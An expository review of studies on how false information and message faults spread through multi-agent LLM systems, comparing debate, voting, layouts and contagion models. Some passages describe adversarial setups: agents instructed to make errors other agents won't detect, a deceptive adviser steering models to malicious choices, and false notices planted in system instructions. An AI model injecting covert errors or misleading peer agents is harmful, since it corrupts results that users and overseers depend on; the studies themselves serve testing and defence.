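The main agent in UnCoBench judges the evidence alone. When several agents discuss a question, each also sees the others' answers, so a well-informed agent might correct a misinformed one, but it can also be misled by it.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with agents that were not trying to deceive one another. Three copies of a model debated a question after some of them had read a passage containing a relevant falsehood. The questions covered commonsense reasoning, factual knowledge and moral judgement. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

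The experiment's most useful feature is its control, in which three copies of the same model answered separately and the majority answer won. The same number of copies had read the false passage as in the debate. Without this control, a debate with one misinformed agent can look robust simply because the other two outnumber it.

When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than having the agents vote separately. On the moral questions, debate that also ended in a vote was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded a colleague that would otherwise have voted against it. Debate helped mainly when two or all three agents had read the falsehood, improving on the separate vote by up to 24 points.

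Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than a well-informed dissenter's. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its colleagues far more often, so it had more chances to change their minds. Other agents also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62%) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

Majorities also tended to win without convincing most of the misinformed agents. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. That is good enough if the group's vote is the only output, but less reassuring if a misinformed agent does further work, since it probably still holds the false belief.

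The bus pipeline has even less protection, because it has one researcher and no vote. Its analyst is closer to a single agent that reads a false passage, and in that condition the models' accuracy fell by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points.

A one-sentence warning worked much better here than in UnCoBench. When all three agents had read the falsehood, telling them that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting, whereas adding a verifier agent never raised accuracy. The warning caused no significant loss when the passage was true. The two studies used different models, but they also gave agents different tasks. Becker and colleagues' agents had one suspect passage and could give it less weight, while an agent in UnCoBench has to find the faulty reply among several good ones and then ask for a replacement.

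These effect sizes apply to particularly effective falsehoods. In the debates, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two model judges had confirmed as misleading. On the commonsense and moral questions, the passages that failed this check did between a seventh and a third as much damage to single agents.

### Deference without evidence

Agents may also give way to colleagues who offer no reasons. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer a question and then see only the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were split and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

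Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly overstates the asymmetry, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The lack of explanations may also matter. In one of Becker and colleagues' commonsense tests, where agents could explain themselves, true information spread more effectively than false information. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three.

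Deference varies widely between models. When all their peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less deference on average in 12 open-weight models. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. The two studies used different models and measures, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

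Soffer and colleagues mainly studied how models respond to their peers' apparent identity. Models followed the wrong majority in 16.7% of trials when the peers belonged to their own group and in 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had this effect, and a model assigned to Group Blue followed a wrong majority from Group Green only 4.2% of the time. The model gave less weight to outsiders rather than checking their answer more carefully, so it could also ignore a correct answer from them.

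A single correct peer didn't reliably help either. If that peer came from the other group, models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong majority (21.4%). Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned first. The result gives testers a reason to keep names, roles and model labels the same in both halves of a paired run, since changing any of them might alter how readily the analyst accepts the researcher's notes.

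Models are much harder to mislead when they can easily check a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took arithmetic and logic problems that a model had already solved and inserted a false intermediate result as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The model adopted the false result in at most one task out of 30 (3.3%). When the researchers instructed one of the models to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. This setup resembles the blind-trust fault in MAS-FIRE. Both models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, are older, but the contrast is large.

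The same false claim was far more damaging inside the model's own reasoning, where Qwen2.5-72B adopted it 83% of the time on the arithmetic problems. At a handoff, the analyst may treat the false driving range in the researcher's message as a claim to check, but may be less likely to question it after copying it into its own working. Chen and colleagues planted the claim directly and did not test this sequence.

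They also found that models often worked out the right answer without saying that the earlier claim was wrong. An analyst that does this produces a sound analysis but leaves the error in the researcher's notes, where another agent may find it.

### When asking again doesn't help

In UnCoBench, an agent can recover by asking just one well-chosen question. A faulty researcher might repeat its mistake when asked, which could make the analyst more confident in it, so the analyst would need a second source. A high UnCoBench score therefore shows that an agent can spot a mismatch and ask about it, but not that it can handle a colleague that is genuinely mistaken.

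The main agent also wrote the question, so it can compare the reply with what it asked for. In the bus pipeline, the writer didn't ask the researcher anything and sees only the analyst's version, which may no longer mention mild weather. Most UnCoBench tasks end within a few rounds, while the original request is still recent. In longer tasks, it can be harder to trace a reply back to the request. Even when agents notice a problem, they may not fix it. In about a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents detected a problem but never removed the faulty state.

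UnCoBench gives no credit for caution. An answer counts only if both the decision and the number are right, so an agent that reports it couldn't confirm Vance's March clearance scores the same as one that wrongly rejects him, even though a committee would much prefer the first.

The agents in UnCoBench don't try to deceive each other, but in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), an adviser sometimes tried to mislead the models being tested. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose a good online deal, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Bad advice reduced their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. The results for individual models are rough because there were only 4 to 10 tasks of each kind, but success fell in all three kinds. *Inter-Agent Influence*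 (2026) found a similar pattern, with agents approving a partner's request in at least 40% of conversations where the partner made a false claim, compared with 27% where it made none.

The models could often identify bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), deceptive advice averaged −0.47 and honest advice 0.54. Warning the models that the adviser might be manipulative improved performance under bad advice by 18 points on average, but lowered it by nearly 16 points when the advice was good.

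A tester can use the same kind of question to diagnose a pipeline. After a run in which the analyst relied on the false range, the tester gives a fresh copy of the analyst the original request and the researcher's reply, and asks whether the reply answers the request. If the copy spots the problem, the analyst probably could have caught it but didn't check during the task. If the copy misses it too, a reminder to check is unlikely to be enough.

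## How the layout of the workflow affects the damage

Each agent in the bus pipeline receives input only from the one before it, so if the analyst misses a false driving range, the writer sees nothing that contradicts it. Other layouts may let later agents look at the evidence again. Two fault-injection studies have compared layouts, and their results seem to conflict, since hierarchies held up best in one study and failed almost every time in the other.

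### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang and colleagues also compared layouts in the study that introduced AutoTransform and AutoInject, which was posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, two for each of three layouts. Messages go one way in the linear systems, agents talk back and forth as equals in the flat ones, and in the hierarchical ones some agents work on the answer while another directs them or judges the result.

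| Layout | System | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Coding problems solved without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0% | 26.8% |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester | 76.2% | 40.9% |
| Flat | Camel | Assistant | User (also an agent) | 62.2% | 29.3% |
| Flat | SPP | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2% | 34.8% |
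| Hierarchical | MAD | One of two debaters | Judge | 62.2% | 53.7% |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | Solver | Critic | 72.6% | 49.4% |

The last two columns show results for GPT-3.5 when AutoInject corrupted a fifth of the lines in every message from the faulty agent. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and both models are now very old. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the 164 coding problems. The other four systems also did three more tasks: 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare.

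Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points out of 100 in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones, across the tasks, both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and so has a better chance of rejecting a bad one.

The coding results fit the overall ranking less neatly than the averages do. The flat systems lost slightly more than the linear ones (about 32 points against 29), and AgentVerse lost as many points as MetaGPT, though it started from a higher score. Most of the hierarchical advantage in coding comes from MAD, a debate in which the judge receives two complete answers. In a later check with Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchical layout again did best, but the flat layout lost more than the linear one when AutoInject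 supplied the errors. The evidence for ranking hierarchy first is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order of the other two.

Another check used the arithmetic questions to compare a star of four agents with a group in which all four exchanged answers. The star lost 6 points under one method and 8 under the other, while the fully connected group lost 8 and 12. These differences amount to one and two questions out of 50, which could easily be chance.

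### Why the task changes the score

Code generation fell most, by an average of 22.6 points. Arithmetic fell by 9.9, the comparison of chatbot answers by 5.4 and translation by 4.7. Huang and colleagues suggest that code and arithmetic demand more rigour, so small errors do more harm.

The scoring also explains some of the difference. When AutoInject corrupted the work of a GPT-3.5 agent working alone, the agent's coding score fell from 58.4 to 15.2, but its translation score fell only from 68.4 to 61.1. One bad line can make a program fail its tests, whereas the translation score measures similarity to a reference text, so the sentences that are still good count. A bus report with one false range would also lose little on a similarity score, so a tester should check the range itself.

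In some settings, the injected errors improved the results. The largest gain, 12.1%, came from MAD with GPT-3.5 on the 80 pairs of chatbot answers, where a few lucky verdicts could noticeably change the result. But the saved conversations suggest two causes besides chance.

Injected errors can improve the result in two ways. First, an obvious error can prompt a useful review. In one Camel run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a bug, and AutoInject added another just below it. The second agent noticed only the new bug and asked for a correction, but the first agent fixed both. Second, debaters built on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and a jarring error can move the discussion on.

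When a fault triggers a review, the test measures the benefit of the review along with the harm of the fault. To separate them, a tester could add a third run in which nothing is wrong but one agent asks another to check the work again. If that run also does better than the ordinary fault-free run, the pipeline needed more checking even without the fault.

### When the agent at the top is faulty

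The main experiments always put the fault in an agent that did the work, such as a debater or a coder. Some smaller tests moved it to an agent that gave instructions. With AutoTransform, Camel solved 29.3% of the coding problems when the assistant was faulty and 25.3% when the agent instructing it was. MetaGPT solved 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

AgentVerse shows the same tendency on arithmetic. Corrupting the solver's messages lowered its accuracy from 28% to 20%. Corrupting both the solver's and the critic's messages lowered it to 14%, and corrupting both the solver's and the planner's lowered it to 12%. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to make both the solver and the planner faulty, the system answered only 2% of questions correctly. The 5.5-point drop therefore applies when a worker is faulty but its leader is not.

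### Lost and damaged messages in three layouts

The study that seems to contradict this one is *When Messages Go Wrong*, the October 2026 study of message faults by Zhou and colleagues. It covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, drawn from online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the layouts were these:

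- **Sequential.** A planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Flat.** This is the same chain with one more link, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical.** A supervisor gives the task to one worker, receives the worker's evidence, checks it and decides.

Zhou and colleagues interfered with messages at three stages: requests, which instruct an agent or call a tool; observations, which return the output of a website or tool; and evidence handoffs, which pass the finished evidence to the agent that will verify it or make a decision. The main experiment included lost requests and five faults at the evidence handoff, where messages went missing, missed a deadline, lost part of their content, had their content altered, or were replaced by an outdated copy. Further runs tested lost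 and altered observations.

Overall, 80.2% of the faults that reached their target ended in failure. The flat layout still succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, the sequential layout in 3.3% and the hierarchical layout in 3.2%. Nearly all of the flat layout's advantage arose at one stage:

| Fault | Flat layout's lead over the other two |
|---|---|
| Request lost | At most 0.5 points |
| Observation lost | At most 0.7 points |
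| Observation altered | At most 0.3 points |
| Evidence handoff lost | 66.5 to 66.6 points |
| Evidence handoff altered | 41.3 to 42.3 points |

The extra link begins at the worker, after the worker has produced its evidence. If the request never arrives, the worker produces nothing and both routes are empty. If a website's reply is corrupted on its way to the worker, both routes carry whatever evidence the worker produced from it. The evidence handoff is the only point where one route can fail while the other still carries good evidence.

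The headline gap therefore depends on the mix of faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the evidence handoff, where the extra link helps. If the five faults in the table were equally common, the flat layout's average lead would be about 22 points instead of 50. A developer whose pipeline mostly suffers from failed web searches should expect a much smaller lead.

Unusually, the extra link also carried the evidence as it was before the fault-injection software could alter it. In a small follow-up with corrupted evidence, the flat layout succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the ordinary handoff, but failed in all 18 runs when the fault also affected the extra link.

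### A second chance later in the run

Even without a second route, an agent may be able to recover lost information by looking it up again. In the shop-administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical layouts solved between 35% and 76% of tasks after losing an observation, but none after losing the evidence handoff.

The difference came from whether the worker could still collect data. Zhou and colleagues examined the records of 110 DeepSeek runs in which these two layouts had lost an observation. In 82 of them, the worker was still browsing and later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 received no further table, and all failed. The evidence handoff came after browsing had ended, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call.

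In the forum, software and office tasks, no run recovered from a lost request or observation, and Zhou and colleagues found no later step where the agents could have collected the evidence again. The same layout can therefore be fragile on one task and fairly robust on another. For the bus pipeline, it matters whether the researcher is still searching or has already sent its notes when a document fails to arrive.

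The kind of damage matters too. In the flat layout, altered content made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the software runs. When content was partly missing, 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the software runs failed. Some of the failures from missing content reflect the study's strict pass mark.

### The silent failures that remain

In this study, 20.7% of the failures were silent, and messages missing part of their content caused about 70% of those.

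The extra link barely reduced silent failures. In runs matched across layouts, Zhou and colleagues found that the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential layout to 32.1% in the flat one, while silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. As a result, silent failures' share of all failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6%.

The flat layout was still much safer to rely on. If successful runs raise no alarm, about three quarters of the sequential runs that ended without an alarm were failures (17.6 of 23.0), compared with about a fifth of the flat ones (16.6 of 84.5). But someone who acted on every result without an alarm would be misled almost as often per hundred jobs with the flat layout as with the sequential one.

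The extra link works best when a message is obviously missing, because the deciding agent can use the copy. When a damaged message still looks normal, the agent has two plausible versions and no clear reason to prefer either. The extra link then helps only if some agent compares the two versions and investigates any difference.

### Why the two studies disagree about hierarchy

The disagreement mostly comes from using one word for two different arrangements.

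| | Study of faulty agents (2025) | Study of message faults (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Hierarchical" layout | Several agents, with one judging or directing | One supervisor and one worker |
| Fault | Errors in one agent's answers | Messages lost, late, incomplete, altered or outdated |
| Place of the fault | A debater or solver | Mostly the worker's evidence on its way to the supervisor |
| What the top agent can still use | Other agents' answers, and the question itself | Almost nothing |

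MAD's judge has the original question and can compare a faulty debater with a sound one, so it may be able to work out the answer. The supervisor in the later study depends on a single worker for evidence from a website. If that evidence is lost, the supervisor's authority doesn't make up for the missing information. This leaves it in much the same position as the last agent in a chain, which would explain why the hierarchical and sequential layouts scored almost the same.

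The meaning of "flat" also varies between studies. Huang and colleagues apply it to Camel, in which only one agent writes the solution and that agent is the faulty one. Zhou and colleagues use it for a chain with a spare route for the evidence. In each study, the best layout gave the final agent a version of the answer or the evidence that the fault had not reached.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly. An experiment could test it by giving the supervisor two workers on the same task and damaging the evidence from one of them. If the explanation is right, the supervisor should complete many of the tasks it failed with only one worker, provided it notices which evidence is damaged.

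Adding workers is not enough to limit the damage from one faulty agent. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the branches of an agent tree work on different subtasks, so they provide no redundancy, and the final result needs all of them. Suppose a coordinator has three researchers, each right 95% of the time. If one studies range, one price and one charging, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. With the same reporting structure, if all three study range and the coordinator takes the majority answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time.

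The second figure assumes that the researchers make mistakes independently, but three copies of one model reading the same brochure could easily miss the same footnote.

### The position of the fault within a layout

Even within a single layout, the damage depends on where the fault starts. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of five identical agents that predicted from personal data whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital. It replaced the answers of chosen agents with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, along with a sexist justification. It then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

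In a star layout using the small model Qwen3-8B, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing. Replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the final decisions, still fewer than replacing the central agent's first answer did. A tester who made only outer agents fail would conclude that the star was robust.

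In a chain, faults near the end tended to do more damage. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions on average, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. Decisions changed least in networks with many links. With Qwen3-8B, the effect was large only when four of the five agents were biased, and even then it averaged 12% in a fully connected group and 10% in a mesh where each agent received input from three others.

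The links may not explain all of the difference between the layouts. Agents in the two dense layouts made an independent decision before seeing any others, while agents in the chain saw their predecessor's answer first. Every agent also had the complete case, unlike the writer in the bus pipeline, which has never seen the brochure. And not every changed decision was a move toward the bias, since Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from it in chains.

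One result suggests that an error can become more persuasive as agents pass it on. In a ring of five agents, the first receives the fifth's answer and then makes the final decision. Replacing the fifth agent's answer changed about 14% of final decisions, but replacing the fourth agent's answer, which reached the first agent only through the fifth, changed about 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise the crude prejudice when it arrived directly, but not after the fifth agent had paraphrased it. A writer might likewise make a false range seem more credible before the checker sees it.

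### When every route carries the same error

Extra links between agents can't correct a mistake that was in their shared material from the start. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six workflows, including a sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh, on questions that require facts from several documents. They put false information into either one agent's input or the task material shared by all agents.

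Accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points on average, depending on the model, when the error entered at one agent, but by 16 to 27 points when it entered through the shared material. The mesh had many routes, but none led to a clean source, and its accuracy with Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, fell from 38% to 8%. With the same model, the accuracy of a workflow with a feedback loop fell from 34% to 28%.

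The two ways of introducing the error differ in more than position, because an error in shared material reaches several agents instead of one. The comparison still matches a common situation. If the manufacturer's brochure is wrong and all the agents in the bus pipeline read it, they can debate the range at length without finding the mistake. To find it, they need a road test or another independent source.

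### Changing the layout or changing the model

Redesigning a fragile pipeline's workflow is often harder than replacing its model, but it rescued more failed runs in a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. They used 1,408 faulted cases for which they knew the outcome in every combination of model and layout. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the runs that had failed, while switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

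The two changes also rescued mostly different runs. At most 4.7% of the rescued runs were rescued by both changes. A different model may interpret a confusing message correctly, but switching models can't help when the message never arrives.

The choice of model made a difference when there was still good evidence to use. Of the tasks that succeeded without a fault, between 37% and 62% failed under faults in the flat layout, depending on the model. In the other two layouts, about 97% failed with every model. None of the three models was a leading one in 2026, so a stronger model might recover more often, for example by going back to the website if it has the tools.

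But a better model doesn't always reduce the damage. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform on linear systems, the average score fell by 17 points with GPT-3.5 and by 37 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was better at following instructions, including the instruction to make mistakes that the other agents wouldn't detect.

A new layout can also make ordinary work worse. Kim and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents, without planting any faults. Teams with a central coordinator succeeded more often than single agents on a financial-analysis benchmark (63.1% versus 34.9%) but less often on a planning benchmark (28.2% versus 56.8%). The planning tasks needed only a few steps in order, and the teams used much of their budget on messages about those steps.

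Suppose a sturdier layout lowers the bus pipeline's success rate from 80% to 70% when nothing is wrong, but raises it from 10% to 50% when there is a fault. The layout gains 40 percentage points on faulty jobs and loses 10 on the others, so it raises the overall success rate only if faults affect more than one job in five. That threshold changes if a wrong report does much more harm than a missing one, as it would for a council about to buy buses.

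The new layout may also have its own typical failures. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared labelled records of failed runs and found that pipelines arranged in layers tended to lose facts from earlier stages, while groups of equal agents tended to confuse their roles or wait for one another. The records came from existing systems that differed in more than layout, so the association between layout and type of failure may not be causal.

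### Marking the weak handoffs

A tester can mark each handoff where losing the message would leave the next agent with no other source for the information. This is a better guide than the name of the layout. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from travel planning. A flight agent picks an itinerary through a third country. Nobody tells the visa agent about the stopover, so it applies the rules for a direct flight. The visa agent can't notice the problem by rereading its own messages, because none of them mentions the stopover.

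It helps to apply the rule to one important fact at a time, such as the caveat in the bus pipeline that the stated range holds only in mild weather. The table shows where each agent could still find the caveat if it is missing from the message the agent receives.

| Handoff that loses the caveat | Original chain | Researcher's notes also go to the writer and checker | Analyst can also open the brochure |
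|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Nowhere (mark) | Nowhere (mark) | In the brochure |
| Analyst to writer | Nowhere (mark) | In the notes | Nowhere (mark) |
| Writer to checker | Nowhere (mark) | In the notes | Nowhere (mark) |

In the original chain, every handoff gets a mark. Copying the notes to the writer and checker removes two of those marks, but it doesn't help if the researcher missed the footnote, because every copy of the notes will omit it too. Giving the analyst the brochure protects against that mistake but not against errors at the later handoffs. A pipeline with both changes would have no marks for this fact, but three agents would have more to read.

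Before removing a mark, the tester should trace the second source back to the point where it separates from the first, because any fault before that point affects both. A source also has to be available when the agent needs it, so a website that the researcher could revisit doesn't help a checker that can't browse or send a question back.

The marked handoffs are the places to inject faults first, since a false or incomplete message there is most likely to go unchallenged. For the unmarked ones, the tester instead removes the caveat from the analysis but leaves it in the notes, then checks the saved messages to see whether the writer consulted the notes.

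## Predicting how far an error travels

Injecting every kind of fault at every handoff takes many runs, so several researchers have tried to measure how individual agents respond to an error and calculate from that how far it will travel through the pipeline.

The simplest case is a single pass down a one-way chain of five agents. An error that starts with the first agent has to get through four handoffs to reach the last. If each handoff passes it on with probability 0.9, it reaches the last agent 66% of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 6% if the probability is 0.5.

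These figures apply when all errors are equally easy to pass on. Suppose that half of the researcher's errors are so plausible that every agent passes them on, and the other half get through each handoff with probability 0.5. A tester who measured only the first handoff would find that it passes on 75% of errors and predict that 32% reach the last agent. The true figure is 53%, because the errors that survive the early handoffs are mostly the plausible ones.

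The steps may also depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, multiplies the agents' success rates but uses the product only as a reference point. One wrong classification can bias the tax rate, the exemptions and several other decisions, so the real overall success rate may be higher or lower than the product.

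Errors can also shrink along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) scored the unsupported content in answers that agents passed along and revised. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it had more information than the writer in the bus pipeline. The score also averages over all the claims in an answer, so it can fall even if a particular falsehood survives.

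### Treating an error as an infection

When agents exchange messages over several rounds, an error can reach an agent by more than one route, and an agent that has adopted it may later drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. It has three quantities:

- **Adoption probability, sᵢ(t).** The chance that agent i holds the error at round t. Averaged over all agents, this gives error coverage, the share of agents that have adopted the error.
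- **Transmission rate, β.** The chance that a colleague who holds the error gets agent i to adopt it in the next round, if agent i reads that colleague's messages.
- **Recovery rate, δ.** The chance that an agent holding the error drops it in a given round, for whatever reason.

For an agent i that reads two colleagues, j and k, the update from one round to the next is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − (1 − β × sⱼ(t)) × (1 − β × sₖ(t))]

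The first half covers the case where the agent already holds the error and keeps it, and the second half covers the case where it doesn't hold the error but at least one colleague passes it on. Each additional colleague adds another factor to the product.

Suppose the checker reads messages from both the analyst and the writer. The analyst certainly holds the false driving range, the writer holds it with probability 0.4, and the checker holds it with probability 0.2. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 0.1. The analyst fails to pass the error on with probability 0.5 and the writer with probability 0.8, so both fail with probability 0.4, and at least one passes it on with probability 0.6. The checker's new probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66.

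The equation assumes the analyst and the writer are independent sources. If the writer copied the range from the analyst, a careful checker would not count the copy as a second piece of evidence, and the equation would overstate the risk.

### The condition for early growth

While few agents hold the error, the model gives a simple condition for whether it will spread:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is the table of who reads whose messages, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent starts with a number and each round replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads, ρ(A) is the factor by which the total grows per round in the long run.

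If five agents all read one another, each agent's number becomes the sum of the other four. The total quadruples every round, so the spectral radius is 4. In a star where a hub exchanges messages with four other agents, the total quadruples every two rounds, so the spectral radius is 2.

In a one-way chain, the first agent doesn't read any agent's output, so its number becomes zero after one round. The second agent's number becomes zero after two rounds, and all the numbers are zero after five, so the spectral radius is 0.

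*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the same threshold for diseases and points out that it depends only on the spectral radius, not on local details of the network. This makes the condition easy to calculate but useless for a one-way chain, whose spectral radius is zero. The transmission rate multiplied by zero is always zero, which can never exceed the recovery rate.

Xie and colleagues did build their chain strictly one way, with a link from each agent only to the next. They ran 20 trials of each layout with five agents and estimated β and δ from the results. Combining their estimates with the spectral radius of each layout gives:

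| Layout | Spectral radius | β | δ | β × ρ(A) − δ | Final coverage observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| All agents read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 92% |

The condition predicts that an error in the chain will slowly fade, yet it reached nearly every agent.

The condition describes what happens if messages keep circulating, but an error can contaminate a chain in one pass. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes how a disturbance in some lopsided networks can grow for a while before it dies out, even though the eigenvalues indicate long-run decline. A pipeline that delivers its report after one pass finishes before that long-run decline applies.

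The update equation itself handles the chain well. It gives coverage of about 93% after four rounds when the error starts at the first agent and the rates are those estimated for the chain. A tester with a one-way pipeline should therefore ignore the growth condition and either run the equation round by round or multiply along the chain.

The same problem affects any workflow in which messages never return to an earlier agent, however many forward links it has. By contrast, if the checker in the bus pipeline can send a draft back to the writer, this feedback raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1. A useful safeguard therefore makes the layout look more dangerous, unless the tester also measures how much the feedback raises the recovery rate.

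### How much the contagion model explains

The model's curves follow the observed coverage closely, but this is an easy test because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to four points for each layout. They also started every agent in the model at the same adoption probability, although the error in the experiment began at one agent. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict how an error spreads from a particular starting point.

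The error in these trials was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact string. This shows how readily agents copy text, but an agent that copies a codeword it has no reason to doubt may still question a false driving range. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to records of more realistic attacks, where its average squared error was 0.029, compared with at most 0.0045 for the codewords.

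Even where messages circulate, the growth condition doesn't reliably separate contained errors from spreading ones. When Xie and colleagues added a safeguard that tracks and checks claims, final coverage in one star workflow fell from 80% to 4%, but the condition still predicted growth because the estimated recovery rate was zero. They describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

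Crossing the threshold also doesn't make a large outbreak certain. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derived a similar threshold and simulated networks of 32 agents, counting an error as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted it. Outbreaks occurred in about 5% of runs at a growth factor of 0.64, below the threshold of 1, and in only about 20% at 1.2. The chance of an outbreak rose gradually, without a sharp jump at the threshold.

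Whether extra links raise the risk depends on whether they weaken the existing ones. If every link carries the same influence, an agent with more links exposes more agents to its errors. But if each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its links, Niu and colleagues show that the threshold does not depend on the number of links. In a pipeline, the effect of extra links therefore depends on whether an agent that sends its notes to five other agents instead of two still persuades each of them as strongly.

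Niu and colleagues tested the first case with six copies of grok-4.3. They planted a false answer in one copy and varied how many others could read it. On average, 0.67 of two readers, 1.33 of four and 1.67 of five adopted the answer, or one third each time. But the prompts displayed a reliability figure for every source, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that more readers means more adoptions when the chance of persuading each reader stays the same, but it doesn't show how often agents believe a false message that comes without a reliability figure.

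A tester who borrows a threshold from a contagion model should first check what the model's matrix contains. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) found that three agents' preferences for certain styles of reasoning faded along a chain but reinforced one another when all three were connected. In Liu's matrix, each agent also influences itself with a weight of 1, so any influence between fully connected agents pushes the spectral radius above 1. Liu acknowledges this and relies on how far the radius exceeds 1.

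### Tracing a false notice through six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also traced a more realistic error through six existing frameworks for building agent systems. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's system-level instructions, then counted how many of the three or four agents in each system adopted it.

| Framework | Layout | Average final coverage |
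|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The layout affected how fast the notice spread more than its final coverage. Coverage rose one step at a time in the chains and jumped in the stars once the hub adopted the notice. In the meshes, the notice reached nearly everyone within three steps. Some systems had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but that alone didn't reliably stop the spread.

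These results are close to a worst case because the notice was in the agent's system-level instructions, which an agent normally has good reason to accept. The agent may then present the notice to other agents as an established fact. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, without trying to make it look authoritative, it reached the final result in few or none of the runs in most settings. The highest rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics problems. The two experiments used different claims and measures, but the difference is large enough that the table should not be read as the rate at which ordinary mistakes spread.

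In the two star systems, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. Infection reached 100% in both when the error was planted at the hub. When it was planted at an outer agent, infection was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One infected agent out of four would already be 25%, so these lower figures must either exclude the agent where the error started or include runs in which that agent never repeated the error.

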